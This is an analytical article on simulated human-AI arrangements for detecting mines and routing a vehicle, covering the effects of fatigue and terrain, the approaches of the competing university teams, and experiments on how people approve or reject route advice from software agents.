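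Researchers have since added two abilities to the puzzle that also feature in the minefield simulation. With *remote sensing*, the traveller can spend resources to learn the state of a distant road, as the drone spends a minute filming one. With *neutralisation*, which *Canadian Traveler Problem with Neutralizations* (2019) adds to the original puzzle, the traveller can spend resources to open a blocked road, as the vehicle spends an hour removing a mine. Singh classes the minefield as a Canadian Traveller Problem with both. In the textbook version, however, looking at a road shows for certain whether it is open, while drone footage gives only a probability, and nobody knows for certain until the vehicle has driven the road.

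A small example shows what information is worth in such a problem. Suppose the direct road takes 20 minutes and has a 25 percent chance of holding a mine, while a detour that is certainly safe takes 40 minutes. Taking the direct road without looking costs

20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35 minutes

on average, so the vehicle should risk it. If a perfect scan first showed whether the mine was there, the vehicle would take the direct road three times out of four and the detour otherwise:

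0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 minutes.

The scan can therefore save at most 10 minutes. The scan and an AI label take only two minutes in total. Human analysis takes half an hour, three times as long as it could save, even if the human never makes a mistake.

Computing the best policy for a whole map is much harder. According to *Heuristics for the Canadian traveler problem with neutralizations*, the leading exact method can solve only small cases in practice, so the paper proposes shortcuts that run in under a second. Singh and Szajnfarber use simple routing rules that compare the roads at the current junction. Some of the delay in their results may come from these rules, in which case better planning would reduce it no matter who did the classifying.

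### A mine costs time, never the vehicle

The competition's original rules made the ground vehicle "100 percent effective" at detecting and clearing mines. The organisers added lethal mines in the last round, but the 2026 simulation keeps the original rule, under which the vehicle always survives.

Each mine hit also adds an hour to the traversal time, so it counts against an arrangement on both measures. If one arrangement hits more mines than another and still has a shorter traversal time, it is faster even with the time spent clearing those mines included.

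The time penalty for hitting a mine is also small enough to make recklessness look efficient. On a grid of five by five junctions with the start and the destination at opposite corners, the optimistic path is four diagonals, or 113 minutes of driving. If a quarter of the roads hold mines, a vehicle that ignored the danger would hit one mine on average and arrive after 173 minutes. A vehicle that waited a minute for each scan and 30 minutes for a human to classify each road would need 237 minutes, even if all four roads were clear. A hit would have to delay the vehicle by more than two hours before consulting the human became faster. For a lethal minefield, the number of hits therefore matters more than the traversal time, which barely reflects how much harm each hit would do.

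### The first version's numbers

Singh presented the first results in September 2024 at a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, in a session on human-AI trust (SERC, 2024). SERC's report on the workshop noted that people commonly prescribe a human in the loop, and that the difficulty is "determining the optimal placement of human involvement" and its effect on performance and risk (SERC, 2025).

The map had a start, an end and six junctions between them. Driving a road took 20 minutes, and clearing a mine added 40. Singh and Szajnfarber reported average times of 75.6 minutes for the AI alone, 101.8 for the combination and 212 for humans alone. The vehicle hit mines only when the AI worked alone. It got through without a hit in 80 percent of those runs, hit one mine in 18.4 percent and two in 1.6 percent.

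These figures don't all agree. The distribution for the AI alone implies

0.184 × 1 + 0.016 × 2 = 0.216 hits per run,

while the summary table gives 0.26. The timing supports the lower number. Runs without a mine took 67 minutes, and 67 + 0.216 × 40 = 75.6, which is exactly the reported mean. With 0.26 hits the mean would be 77.4. Clearance can't explain the other disagreement, between the chart's 137 minutes and the table's 212 for humans alone, because the humans never hit a mine.

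The combination takes 26.2 minutes longer than the AI alone and avoids 0.216 hits, which is about 121 extra minutes per hit avoided. The table's figure of 0.26 would give about 100. Humans alone take another 110 minutes, or 35 if the chart's 137 minutes for humans alone is correct, and avoid no further hits because the combination already has none.

The combination took 101.8 minutes, about 35 more than the AI needed in its mine-free runs. One five-minute look by an approver and one redone road would account for the difference, although detours may have contributed. That suggests the expert closely studied about one road per crossing, which was enough to prevent the hits because the expert was so reliable. The humans in the 2026 version are wrong on 15 to 35 percent of roads even when fresh, so the same amount of checking would not reliably prevent hits in that version.

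### Seven ways to classify a road

The 2026 version separates two decisions: how to label a road, and which road to take when the planned one is "not clear". Seven classification rules and three routing rules combine to make 21 arrangements. Most of their names come from the earlier classification by Singh and Szajnfarber.

A single road can show how the classification rules differ. Suppose the road is wooded, the AI would label it "clear, 74 percent", and the human would label it "not clear, 68 percent". Any rule that uses a confidence threshold sets it at 75 percent. The times come from the first version, with the human and the AI working one after the other and no separate time added for reviewing the AI's confidence.

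| Arrangement | Rule | Label | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | The human labels every road | Not clear | 30 |
| AI only | The AI labels every road | Clear | 1 |
| Human-AI team | The human labels grassy and rocky roads, the AI labels swampy, sandy and wooded ones | Clear | 1 |
| Human approver | The AI labels the road. If its confidence is below the human's threshold, the human redoes the work and the human's label stands | Not clear | 31 |
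| Human along the loop | The AI labels the road and hands it to the human if its own confidence is below the threshold. If they disagree, the more confident label wins | Clear | 31 |
| AI along the loop | The human labels the road and hands it to the AI if the human's own confidence is below the threshold. If they disagree, the more confident label wins | Clear | 31 |
| AI on the loop | Both label every road. If they disagree, the AI's label wins if it is at least 5 points more confident, and otherwise the human's does | Clear | 31 |

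The human approver and the human along the loop are easy to confuse because in both arrangements the AI goes first and the human works only on doubtful roads. Here the human spends 31 minutes in both, but the vehicle avoids the road under one rule and drives down it under the other. The approver's label replaces the AI's, however unsure the approver is. In the hand-over, the human's label counts only if it is more confident than the AI's, so the expert's work can leave the result unchanged. The approver's threshold also moves during the crossing, because the simulated human tires and accepts more, while the hand-over rules start from a fixed threshold.

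Under three of the seven rules ("human only", "AI along the loop" and "AI on the loop"), the human labels every road, so the AI can improve accuracy but can't reduce the time the human spends labeling. Better labels can still save time afterwards if they lead to fewer detours and fewer encounters with mines. Under the other four rules, the AI can label at least some roads by itself.

Letting the more confident label win makes sense in this simulation because confidence always equals accuracy. With an overconfident AI, the same rule would overturn correct human labels.

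### Three ways to choose another road

When the planned road is "not clear", the "AI only" routing rule estimates how long each alternative will take:

expected time = T × C + (T + R) × (1 − C)

T is the driving time, R is the 60 minutes it takes to remove a mine, and C is the confidence that the road is clear. The formula simplifies to T + 60 × (1 − C), the driving time plus the average delay from a mine. The vehicle takes whichever road has the lowest total among those that bring it closer to its destination.

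A 20-minute road at 75 percent confidence has an expected time of 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. A 28.28-minute diagonal at 90 percent has an expected time of 28.28 + 6 = 34.28 minutes, so the vehicle takes the diagonal to save an expected 43 seconds. Each percentage point of confidence reduces the expected time by 0.6 minutes, so a diagonal needs about 14 points more confidence than a straight road to make up for its length.

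This formula treats confidence as the chance that the road is clear, but in the 2026 version confidence is the classifier's accuracy, and the two differ when most roads are safe. Suppose a quarter of the roads hold mines, and a classifier is right on 75 percent of the mined roads and 75 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100 roads, it labels about 56 safe ones and 6 mined ones "clear". A "clear" label is then right 90 percent of the time, and the 20-minute road takes 26 minutes on average. By the same reasoning, the diagonal takes 30.4 minutes, so the straight road is faster after all. If the simulated labels behave like this, the routing rule overestimates the danger and produces some detours that speed alone would not justify.

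Under the "human selector" rule, the software ranks the available roads by safety, meaning the confidence of a "clear" label, and by progress towards the destination, without estimating times. It adds the two ranks, and the human takes the road with the best total, or the safest of the tied roads if there is a tie.

"Executive command" starts with the AI's rule and changes its settings during the crossing. After the vehicle meets a mine, it switches to a cautious mode and, among the roads that make progress, takes the one most confidently labeled "clear". If the crossing takes twice as long as expected, it switches to a bold mode and takes whichever clear road makes the most progress.

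Suppose three alternatives are labelled "clear" and all lead closer to the destination:

| Road | Driving time | Confidence | Expected time | Safety rank | Progress rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight | 20 min | 65% | 41 min | 3 | 1 |
| B, diagonal | 28.28 min | 85% | 37.28 min | 1 | 2 |
| C, straight | 20 min | 80% | 32 min | 2 | 3 |

The AI's rule picks road C, which has the lowest expected time. The human selector picks road B, whose ranks add up to 3. Executive command picks C at first, B after a mine, and A when the vehicle is late.

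The definition of "late" is generous because the expected time assumes that a human classifies every road on the first optimistic path. For the four diagonals in the earlier example, the expected time is about 233 minutes, so bold mode would begin after 466. An AI that classified those roads itself should finish in about 121 minutes if they were clear, so it would have to take nearly four times as long before the human told it to hurry.

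Fixed rules, not people, chose the roads in these runs. The selector always takes the top-ranked road, and the commander always switches modes at the same two triggers. The simulation can show how those rules affect speed and risk, but an experienced operator might notice something the ranking leaves out, or ignore the ranking altogether. Singh's thesis presents such testbeds as a way to find arrangements worth testing with people.

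### Who judges which terrain

The competition's organisers had measured how well the AI and the human expert found mines at four test events, at two sites in the morning and at night. For the 2026 simulation, Singh and Szajnfarber gave each classifier a range of accuracy for each terrain. They meant the human to be steadier, and the AI to be excellent in narrow conditions but unreliable elsewhere.

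| Terrain | AI accuracy | AI midpoint | Human accuracy | Human midpoint | Who labels it in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy | 80–85% | 82.5% | 70–80% | 75% | AI |
| Swampy | 60–70% | 65% | 65–70% | 67.5% | AI |
| Wooded | 55–75% | 65% | 65–75% | 70% | AI |
| Rocky | 55–75% | 65% | 70–85% | 77.5% | Human |
| Grassy | 65–75% | 70% | 75–85% | 80% | Human |

Singh and Szajnfarber describe the human-AI team as giving each road to whichever classifier has the advantage, but on accuracy alone this is true of only three terrains. The team gives swampy and wooded roads to the AI, although the human's accuracy midpoint is higher there, by 2.5 and 5 points respectively. This makes sense if speed also matters, because half an hour of human work improves the label least on those two terrains.

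If all five terrains are equally common and the first version's times still apply, the midpoints give these averages:

| Who labels the roads | Average accuracy | Minutes per road |
|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere | 69.5% | 1 |
| The team as designed | 74.0% | 12.6 |
| Human everywhere except on sand | 75.5% | 24.2 |
| Human everywhere | 74.0% | 30 |

The team is as accurate on average as the human alone and takes less than half the time. It is more accurate than the human on sand, which exactly offsets its lower accuracy in swamp and woodland. Giving the human those two terrains would raise accuracy by 1.5 points but almost double the team's time. If a quarter of the roads were mined and the vehicle drove every road labelled "clear", each mine avoided would take about 3,100 extra minutes of analysis. Someone who expected a mine to kill might still accept the delay.

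The best split depends on the accuracies and on how much time matters. For the same mission, Purdue's team used a method that tries different allocations and favours those that have worked well. It came to favour the human on rocky and swampy ground and the AI on sandy and wooded ground, which matches the other university's result for woodland but not for swamp.

### Results that fall outside the bounds

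Before settling on the 21 arrangements, Singh and Szajnfarber reported results in September 2025 from a version with more elaborate human behaviour. The approver came to trust the AI as each correct label lowered the confidence the approver demanded, while a mine raised it by 20 percent. A human who had labelled many roads "clear" in a row grew suspicious and more inclined to ask the AI. The AI on the loop needed a lead of 10 points to overrule the human, twice the margin used in the later version.

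People also had more ways to take part in routing. They could replace the whole planned route with a safer one that took at most 15 percent longer, and they could veto the AI's choice of road when the next-fastest road lay on terrain that the AI judged more reliably. The 2026 version has no veto, no human who stops a moving vehicle and no remote helper who answers the vehicle's questions, so its 21 arrangements cannot show how those positions compare.

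Singh and Szajnfarber tested the 2025 results with an analysis of variance, which checks whether the differences between groups are larger than chance variation between runs would produce. The arrangement and the environment (the map's size, terrain and density of mines) both had statistically significant effects, and so did their interaction. This means the gap between two arrangements changed with the environment, so a comparison on one map may not hold on another. A significant effect can still be small, because running more crossings can make even a tiny difference significant, and the 2026 version ran 5,000 for each environment.

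The results for the mixed systems in the 2025 version also fell outside the range between the "bounding cases" of the human alone and the AI alone. In the first version, the combination's time was between those of the human and the AI, and its hits matched the humans'.

The accuracy table shows how that can happen. Suppose both classifiers label every road and the more confident label is always used. If accuracy varies evenly within each range, this rule is right on about 70.8 percent of wooded roads, compared with 70 percent for the human and 65 percent for the AI, because it uses the AI's label on roads where the AI does better. Averaged over the five terrains, it is right 75.8 percent of the time. This makes it more accurate than either classifier alone, but it is also slower, at 31 minutes per road.

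## What changed when the map grew and the terrain shifted

In their 2025 version, Singh and Szajnfarber also found that enlarging the map changed how some arrangements compared with others, even with the same density of mines and the same confidence. In their article for *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), they tested the 21 arrangements in two experiments, one with a larger map and one with a single terrain instead of a mixture. They expected the larger map to be harder on people, who tire, and the change of terrain to be harder on the AI.

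### A human who tires with every decision

The first experiment used six maps, from 5 by 5 junctions to 15 by 15. A quarter of the roads held mines, and the vehicle made 5,000 simulated crossings of each map. Each decision the human made lowered the bottom of their accuracy range by 0.3 percentage points and the top by 0.2, so they became less accurate and less consistent. Singh and Szajnfarber count this as a penalty of 0.5 points per decision and cap the total at 35 points, which the human would reach after 70 decisions. By then the midpoint of the range would have fallen by 17.5 points.

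The human also becomes more willing to rely on the AI, because the relevant confidence thresholds fall by half a percentage point per decision. An approver who starts by accepting only AI labels with at least 75 percent confidence has a threshold of 65 percent after 20 decisions. The AI's confidence on grass is never lower than that, so the approver now accepts every label on grass.

The simulated AI doesn't tire. On four of the five terrains the human starts out more accurate and eventually falls behind:

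| Terrain | Fresh human | AI | Decisions until the human is no better than the AI | Human at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 77.5% | 65% | 50 | 60% |
| Grassy | 80% | 70% | 40 | 62.5% |
| Wooded | 70% | 65% | 20 | 52.5% |
| Swampy | 67.5% | 65% | 10 | 50% |
| Sandy | 75% | 82.5% | 0 | 57.5% |

These figures use the midpoints of the accuracy ranges. A fully tired human in a swamp does no better than a coin toss.

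This matters only if a crossing lasts long enough, which depends on how many roads the human has to label. Averaged over the five terrains, a fresh human calls about 38 percent of planned roads "not clear", and each of those labels means classifying about six more roads, so the human makes roughly 1 + 0.38 × 6 = 3.3 labels per junction. If the start and the destination are at opposite corners, the shortest route has four roads on the smallest map and 14 on the largest, so a human who labels everything makes about 13 decisions on the smallest map and 46 on the largest. Detours would add more.

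The human's average accuracy falls from 74 percent to about 71 percent after 13 decisions, still above the AI's 69.5 percent, and to 62.5 percent after 46. Over the whole long crossing, the human is right about 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the AI, and takes far longer. Fatigue also compounds, because a less accurate human raises more false alarms and so has more roads to label.

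### Which arrangements passed the fatigue on

On the small maps, the arrangements hit similar numbers of mines and differed mainly in speed. As the maps grew, the risk increased when a human labelled every road or approved the AI's labels. With AI-only classification, the risk on each road didn't rise, though longer routes still had more roads on which to hit a mine.

A tired human classifier does raise the risk of meeting a mine. When a fresh human calls a road "clear", the chance that it holds a mine is about one in ten. The chance is about one in eight for the AI and one in five for a human at the cap. A vehicle that picked roads at random would meet a mine on one in four, so a human at the cap provides little protection.

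The fixed human-AI team, in which the human labels only grassy and rocky roads, held up fairly well, probably because the human's lead over the AI is largest on those terrains and so takes longest for fatigue to cancel. If the five terrains are equally common, the human handles two-fifths of the labels, or about 18 on the largest map. By the same arithmetic, that many decisions lower the human's accuracy by 4.5 points, which still leaves the human ahead of the AI on both terrains.

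The other three classification rules, the two hand-over rules and "AI on the loop", were also much less sensitive to map size than the human-only and approval rules. All three compare the human's confidence with the AI's when their labels disagree. As the human tires, their stated confidence falls, so the AI's label is used more often. Under approval, if the human redoes a label, the new label stands however tired they are. This difference probably explains why approval suffered more than "human along the loop", although the AI goes first in both.

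Comparing confidence protects the system only if tired people know how tired they are. After 46 decisions on grass, the simulated human is right 68.5 percent of the time and reports 68.5 percent confidence, so if an AI reporting 70 percent disagrees, the system uses the AI's label. A real person might still feel 80 percent sure. The system would then use the person's label, and the hand-over would perform as badly as approval.

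Approval had looked much better in the first version of the minefield, where Singh and Szajnfarber used a small map and an expert who never tired. Short trials with a fresh expert can miss a weakness that appears only after dozens of decisions.

### Moving everything onto one kind of ground

The second experiment compared the mixed map with five maps that were entirely grassy, rocky, sandy, swampy or wooded. Terrain affects the results of every arrangement, so the experiment tested whether it affects them all by the same amount. Suppose one arrangement takes 900 minutes on the mixed map and 700 on sand, while another takes 1,000 and 950. The first is 200 minutes faster on sand and the second is 50 minutes faster, so the "difference in differences" is 150 minutes. If it were zero, the move to sand would affect both arrangements equally, and a designer could ignore that move when choosing between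 them.

Singh and Szajnfarber counted any two of the 21 arrangements (210 pairs in all) as different only if the difference passed two tests. It had to be statistically significant at the 0.01 level, after a correction that makes the test stricter when there are many comparisons. It also had to be at least a "small" effect, conventionally a fifth of the typical spread between individual crossings. The second test matters more because each average covers so many crossings that even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

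The table below shows the share of pairs that passed both tests. The middle columns show how much each classifier's accuracy changes when the terrain goes from an even mixture to a single type. These changes are calculated from the midpoints of the accuracy ranges.

| New terrain | Change in human accuracy | Change in AI accuracy | Gap between the changes | Pairs that differ in time | Pairs that differ in hits |
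|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy | +1 | +13 | 12 | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Rocky | +3.5 | −4.5 | 8 | 64.3% | 43.8% |
| Grassy | +6 | +0.5 | 5.5 | 64.3% | 33.8% |
| Swampy | −6.5 | −4.5 | 2 | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| Wooded | −4 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 24.8% | 18.1% |

The wider the accuracy gap between the human and the AI on a terrain, the larger the share of pairs that differ in hits, except that swamp and woodland are in reverse order. Woodland reduces the accuracy of both by nearly the same amount, so it matters less which of them an arrangement relies on. Sand helps the AI far more than the human, and the arrangements differ most there. Much of the result for hits therefore follows from the accuracy ranges that Singh and Szajnfarber chose. A designer with good accuracy figures for each terrain could make a fair guess at it before running the simulation.

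Time is harder to predict than risk. In the swamp, nearly two-thirds of the pairs of arrangements differed in time, but only about an eighth differed in hits. Moving to the swamp changed the arrangements' delays by very different amounts and their risk by similar amounts.

### A robust arrangement can still be a poor one

Human-only classification and "AI along the loop", in which the human labels every road and consults the AI when unsure, changed least across terrains. Both start with the same slow human step on every terrain, and human accuracy varies less than the AI's. The midpoints for human accuracy lie within 12.5 points of one another, and those for the AI within 17.5.

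These two rules were not always the fastest or the safest. On sand, for example, human-only classification was slower and less safe than AI-only classification. An arrangement that is equally slow or equally dangerous everywhere still counts as robust in this sense.

Human approval and "human along the loop" were the rules most sensitive to terrain, because both bring in the human when the AI's confidence is low. If the threshold is 75 percent, the AI's labels on sand never need the human, because its confidence there is 80 to 85 percent, and each road takes one minute. In the swamp the AI's confidence is 60 to 70 percent, so the human has to look at every road, and each takes 31 minutes when the human is fresh.

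Across the 21 arrangements, the gap between the fastest and slowest map ranges from 232 to 954 minutes. Six arrangements have gaps above 700 minutes, and none of the others exceeds 525. These six probably use approval or "human along the loop", since two classification rules, each combined with three routing rules, make six arrangements. The gaps for hits are much closer together, from 1.0 to 1.8 mines.

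Part of a large gap comes from how quickly these arrangements cross sand, where they leave the human out without losing accuracy, so the gap isn't necessarily a fault. Ranking arrangements by how much their results change penalizes that time saving just as it would a loss. A threshold of 90 percent would make "human along the loop" steadier by calling the human on every road, adding half an hour even where the AI is better. For a lethal minefield, an arrangement's result on its worst terrain would be more useful than the gap between its worst and best results.

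The fixed team did badly on this test because it works by sending different terrains to different classifiers, and on these maps there is only one terrain to assign. On grass or rock it becomes human-only classification, and on sand, swamp or woodland it becomes AI-only classification, so its results swing between those of the two. A single-terrain map is the hardest test of a team. A map that was mostly sand with some rocky stretches would preserve part of the team's advantage, but the experiment had no map between an all-terrain mixture and a single terrain.

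If designers know the terrain in advance, Singh and Szajnfarber suggest using whichever arrangement does best on it. If the terrain is uncertain, they suggest accepting a somewhat worse arrangement whose performance varies less. They also raise the possibility of changing arrangements when the environment changes, which is likely to be far easier than changing the AI model, but they caution that there is little theory or evidence on how well human operators can make such switches. Someone also has to notice the change. The simulation gives the vehicle the terrain type, but a gradual change in the mines or the camera might go unnoticed until the hits began to rise.

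### How the other teams handled the same uncertainty

Purdue University's team let the system learn who should have authority. It used a "multi-armed bandit", a method named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but continuing to try them all wastes money on the bad ones. A bandit method therefore mostly uses the choice with the best record and sometimes tries another. In Purdue's system, the choices were ways of dividing control between the human and the AI.

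The accuracy ranges in the 2026 simulation can't explain why Purdue's method favoured the human in the swamp but the AI in woodland, since the human's lead over the AI is larger in woodland. A learner rewarded only for accuracy would pick the human in both. If it were also rewarded for saving time, it would switch from the human to the AI in the swamp first. Purdue may have used different accuracy figures or rewards, or the choice may have been close enough for chance to decide it. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 67.5 percent accurate classifier and a 65 percent accurate one, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 5,600 labelled roads from each.

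Learning has an advantage over a fixed rule when people tire. A bandit that gave more weight to recent results could start sending grassy roads to the AI once the human had fallen behind, while the fixed team would keep sending them to the human. But a bandit learns partly by trying choices that turn out to be worse, which could kill people in a minefield, so most of the learning would have to take place beforehand in simulation.

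The University of Virginia's team used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices through rewards and penalties, to route the vehicle. According to an article on the competition in the same INCOSE issue, the reward depended on the distance to the goal, scanning and encounters with hazards. Because it is often hard to tell why a learned policy chose a particular move, the team added two measures that an operator could follow. The "accuracy avoidance ratio" is the percentage of the vehicle's moves that enter places where mine detection is less than 50 percent accurate, so lower is better. "Surrounding scan confidence" is the average predicted accuracy of the places scanned around the vehicle.

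Both measures describe how reliable the detector is along the route, and neither includes a count of mines. A vehicle could score perfectly on the first measure and still hit a mine. Under the accuracy ranges in the 2026 simulation, a vehicle using AI-only classification would always score perfectly on it, because the AI's accuracy is never below 55 percent. The measures are still useful because an operator can see in advance that the route is entering ground where the labels are unreliable, but learns how many mines were missed only when the vehicle hits them.

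The team from Stevens Institute of Technology compared its system with human-only baselines in thousands of randomised scenarios (Monte Carlo simulation). The team reported that the system was more efficient and resilient in high-risk conditions. The system also logged the AI's decisions so that people could review them after a mission. The reported gains are consistent with the AI's speed advantage in the George Washington simulation, but INCOSE does not give the times or hits needed for a closer comparison.

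Old Dominion University displayed the AI's confidence, adjusted for terrain, before the vehicle acted. Virginia Tech added trust requirements, and tests for them, to the standard engineering process. It also let the human and the AI swap roles as conditions changed. The University of Arizona, the seventh team, missed the final round.

The competition didn't show which of these approaches gets a vehicle across fastest or with the fewest hits. Judges rated how far they agreed with twelve statements about matters such as feasibility, novelty and risk monitoring. None of the statements covered how many mines a vehicle had hit. The organisers dropped each team's highest and lowest ratings and, as Saliba notes, counted only ratings from sponsor and industry judges, to avoid academic bias.

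### What the modellers put in

Human-only crossings become riskier on larger maps because of the simulation's fatigue rule, so this result isn't evidence that real operators tire at this rate. Singh and Szajnfarber write that people will not inevitably lose vigilance, and that they aimed to show how fatigue can degrade a system even when its technical specification and pattern of interaction stay the same. The contrast between arrangements that received the same tired human is more informative, but it also depends on the rule. If fatigue were half as fast, a human labelling everything on the largest map would finish at about 68 percent accuracy and would outperform the AI over the whole crossing.

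Some of the assumptions overstate what people can do. The simulated human never slows down and is always available, but at half an hour per road, 46 labels amount to 23 hours of work without a break. Real staff may also be busy when many vehicles need them at once, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco. Other assumptions understate what people can do, such as the assumption that nobody relieves the operator. Three people sharing the 46 labels would each lose less than 4 points of accuracy, and Singh and Szajnfarber recommend exploring new staffing models for this reason.

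The rule also counts only decisions. A human who waits for the AI to ask for help makes few of them, and so stays fresh in the simulation. But boredom can also cause fatigue, as the article acknowledges, so the simulation probably overstates how well arrangements work when they leave people idle for long periods.

Under the rule, lower thresholds make an approver accept more of the AI's labels, as intended. But in "AI along the loop", the human consults the AI when their own confidence is below the threshold, so lowering it would make a tired human consult the AI less, which is the opposite of the behaviour that Singh and Szajnfarber describe. The article elsewhere calls this threshold static, so the simulation may not have lowered it at all. Whether it did could affect how well this arrangement really copes with fatigue.

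Other research supports the broader claim that no arrangement is best everywhere. Singh and Szajnfarber cite Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in which AI alone detected fake reviews better than humans alone or a human-AI team, while a human-AI team classified birds better than either alone. They also cite Alina Griner's 2012 MIT thesis on planning drone routes, which tested three methods in a variety of environments. The results were worst when people marked general areas and an algorithm filled in the path. When the algorithm drew the path and people could edit it, the results were similar to those of people working alone, and improved as the environment became more difficult. A person and an algorithm shared the planning in both collaborations, and the order in which they worked made the difference.

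### From a testbed to trials with people

In the thesis *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, Singh writes that the simulation is meant to pick candidates for trials with people and to show which variables matter most. Trust is one such variable, since the results of some arrangements changed noticeably when the trust between the human and the AI changed. SERC also lists evaluation with real-world operators as a next step after the competition.

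The thesis places this testing after a design process with four steps. In the minefield they might go as follows:

1. Choose a level of analysis. The designer might study the labelling of a single road, or the whole mission.
2. Allocate the tasks and the relationship at that level. The AI might label each road and a human approve the label.
3. Identify what could go wrong with that arrangement. An approver may tire, accept more labels unread and make more mistakes when redoing the rest.
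4. Assess the system in the environment where it will operate. With troops waiting behind the vehicle and dozens of roads to label, time pressure and fatigue are both likely.

These steps identify likely problems but don't measure them, so Singh built the testbed. Building one for another system requires a map of the workflow, estimates of how well the human and the AI do each task, an account of how they interact, and the conditions the system will face. The estimates are often the hardest to get right, and the terrain results show how much the answer can depend on them.

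Based on the two experiments, "AI along the loop" is a reasonable candidate for trials where the terrain is uncertain. It was among the steadiest arrangements across terrains and fairly resistant to fatigue, though a human has to label every road. For a long crossing of ground known to be mixed, the fixed team is more attractive because it needs much less human time. A trial of "AI along the loop" should begin by checking whether people's stated confidence falls along with their accuracy as they tire. If it doesn't, their wrong labels will override correct ones from the AI.

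## The human approves or selects before the system acts

The minefield simulation used fixed rules in place of a human approver and selector. Real people skim, hesitate and sometimes refuse good advice. Army researchers have measured how much this matters when people choose routes, and the AI company Anthropic has measured it when programmers approve a software agent's commands before they run.

Whether the person approves one proposal or selects from several, the system waits:

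delay = time until the person notices + time to understand the situation + time to decide

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and goes to make coffee. A minute later, the agent needs approval to delete a folder. The programmer returns nine minutes after that, spends a minute working out what the folder contains, and clicks "yes" in five seconds. The agent has been idle for about ten minutes, and a quicker decision would have saved at most five seconds.

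Waiting for human approval makes the system safer only if the person stops a bad proposal. To do that, they need knowledge that didn't come from the AI, enough time to use it, and an acceptable alternative if they refuse. A lone vehicle can usually wait at a junction until the AI proposes a better route, but a convoy driving towards an ambush can't, so refusing a detour may be the most dangerous option.

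### Choosing from a list, or editing a draft

A person choosing among options needs information to compare them, and reading it takes time. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) measured this for the US Army Research Laboratory in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*. Their 120 participants guided simulated soldiers through a town and chose one of three routes at each of ten points. Everyone saw a map with the routes coloured red, yellow or green by how demanding they were. Some also saw figures for each route, and others saw both the figures and a projection for the rest of the mission.

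In one experiment, participants had to watch only the soldiers' energy and the time. In the other, they also had to save battery and fuel for a robot:

| Display | Total deciding time, soldiers only | Total deciding time, with robot | Missed the fuel target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 85 s | 92 s | 8 of 20 people |
| Colours and figures | 103 s | 158 s | 3 of 20 |
| Colours, figures and projection | 103 s | 183 s | 2 of 20 |

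Without the robot, the extra information made little difference. Everyone met the energy target, and the differences in time could be due to chance. With the robot, the figures added about seven seconds to each choice, and far fewer people ran short of fuel. The projection added another two or three seconds per choice, and there was one fewer failure, which could easily be luck. People who saw more information got faster with practice, and by the tenth choice they took about as long as those who saw only colours.

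A colour is quick to read because it leaves out detail. Red could mean that a route used a lot of energy, took a long time or both, so a selector who was short of only time or only energy couldn't tell whether red mattered. A selector also depends on the options listed, so choosing carefully won't help much if all three roads are mined.

Editing gives the person more freedom than choosing from a list. In *Human-RRT collaboration in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle mission path planning*, Griner studied operators working with a "rapidly exploring random tree", an algorithm that grows branches towards randomly chosen points until one reaches the destination. It quickly finds fairly short paths, but its partly random choices may make it hard for a person to work with. Operators flew simulated drone missions in three modes that differed in how they could work with the algorithm.

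In Griner's thesis, the mode with the methods operators liked best did about as well as manual planning on most measures, and the mode with the methods they liked least did significantly worse. According to Singh and Szajnfarber, the first mode let operators edit the algorithm's path, and the second had them mark areas for the algorithm to fill in. Griner could not establish whether the algorithm shortened missions or reduced mental effort. An operator who starts with a draft path doesn't have to draw one, but still has to understand the draft before improving it, which can use up the time saved.

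### Rerouting a convoy on an agent's advice

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people notice bad advice, which neither of those experiments did. It reports two experiments of 60 people each. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three half-hour missions. In each mission, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours, two of which were mistakes. Participants also received messages from their commander, which sometimes reported that a danger on the planned road had cleared, giving them the independent information they needed to recognise a bad suggestion. Meanwhile, they had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

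One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion, another also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how old the underlying information was. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned road. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and RoboLeader's reasons included how it had weighed each hazard.

| Experiment | What RoboLeader showed | Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions refused (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Seconds per decision |
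|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggestion | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| 1 | Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| 1 | Suggestion, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| 2 | Suggestion | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| 2 | Suggestion and reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 2 | Suggestion, reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

(In the first experiment, the reported scores differ by up to 0.2 from what the two error counts imply.)

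In the first experiment, when RoboLeader gave a short reason for its suggestions, people accepted almost two-thirds fewer bad ones and decided just as quickly. The reason probably helped because people could check it. If RoboLeader cited a threat that the commander had just reported as cleared, the mistake was easy to see. Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Nobody had told the participants how to use it, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent.

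Among people who saw no reasons, seeing hazards on both roads seems to have made them more suspicious of RoboLeader without making them much better at telling when it was wrong. In the second experiment they turned down 83 percent of the bad suggestions, up from 46 percent in the first, but also 31 percent of the good ones, up from 7 percent. Wright and colleagues take the drop in bad suggestions accepted as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. People in the second experiment also took three seconds longer per decision and made slightly fewer correct ones, though the drop could be chance. The two experiments used different people and somewhat different tasks, so this comparison is weaker than those within each experiment.

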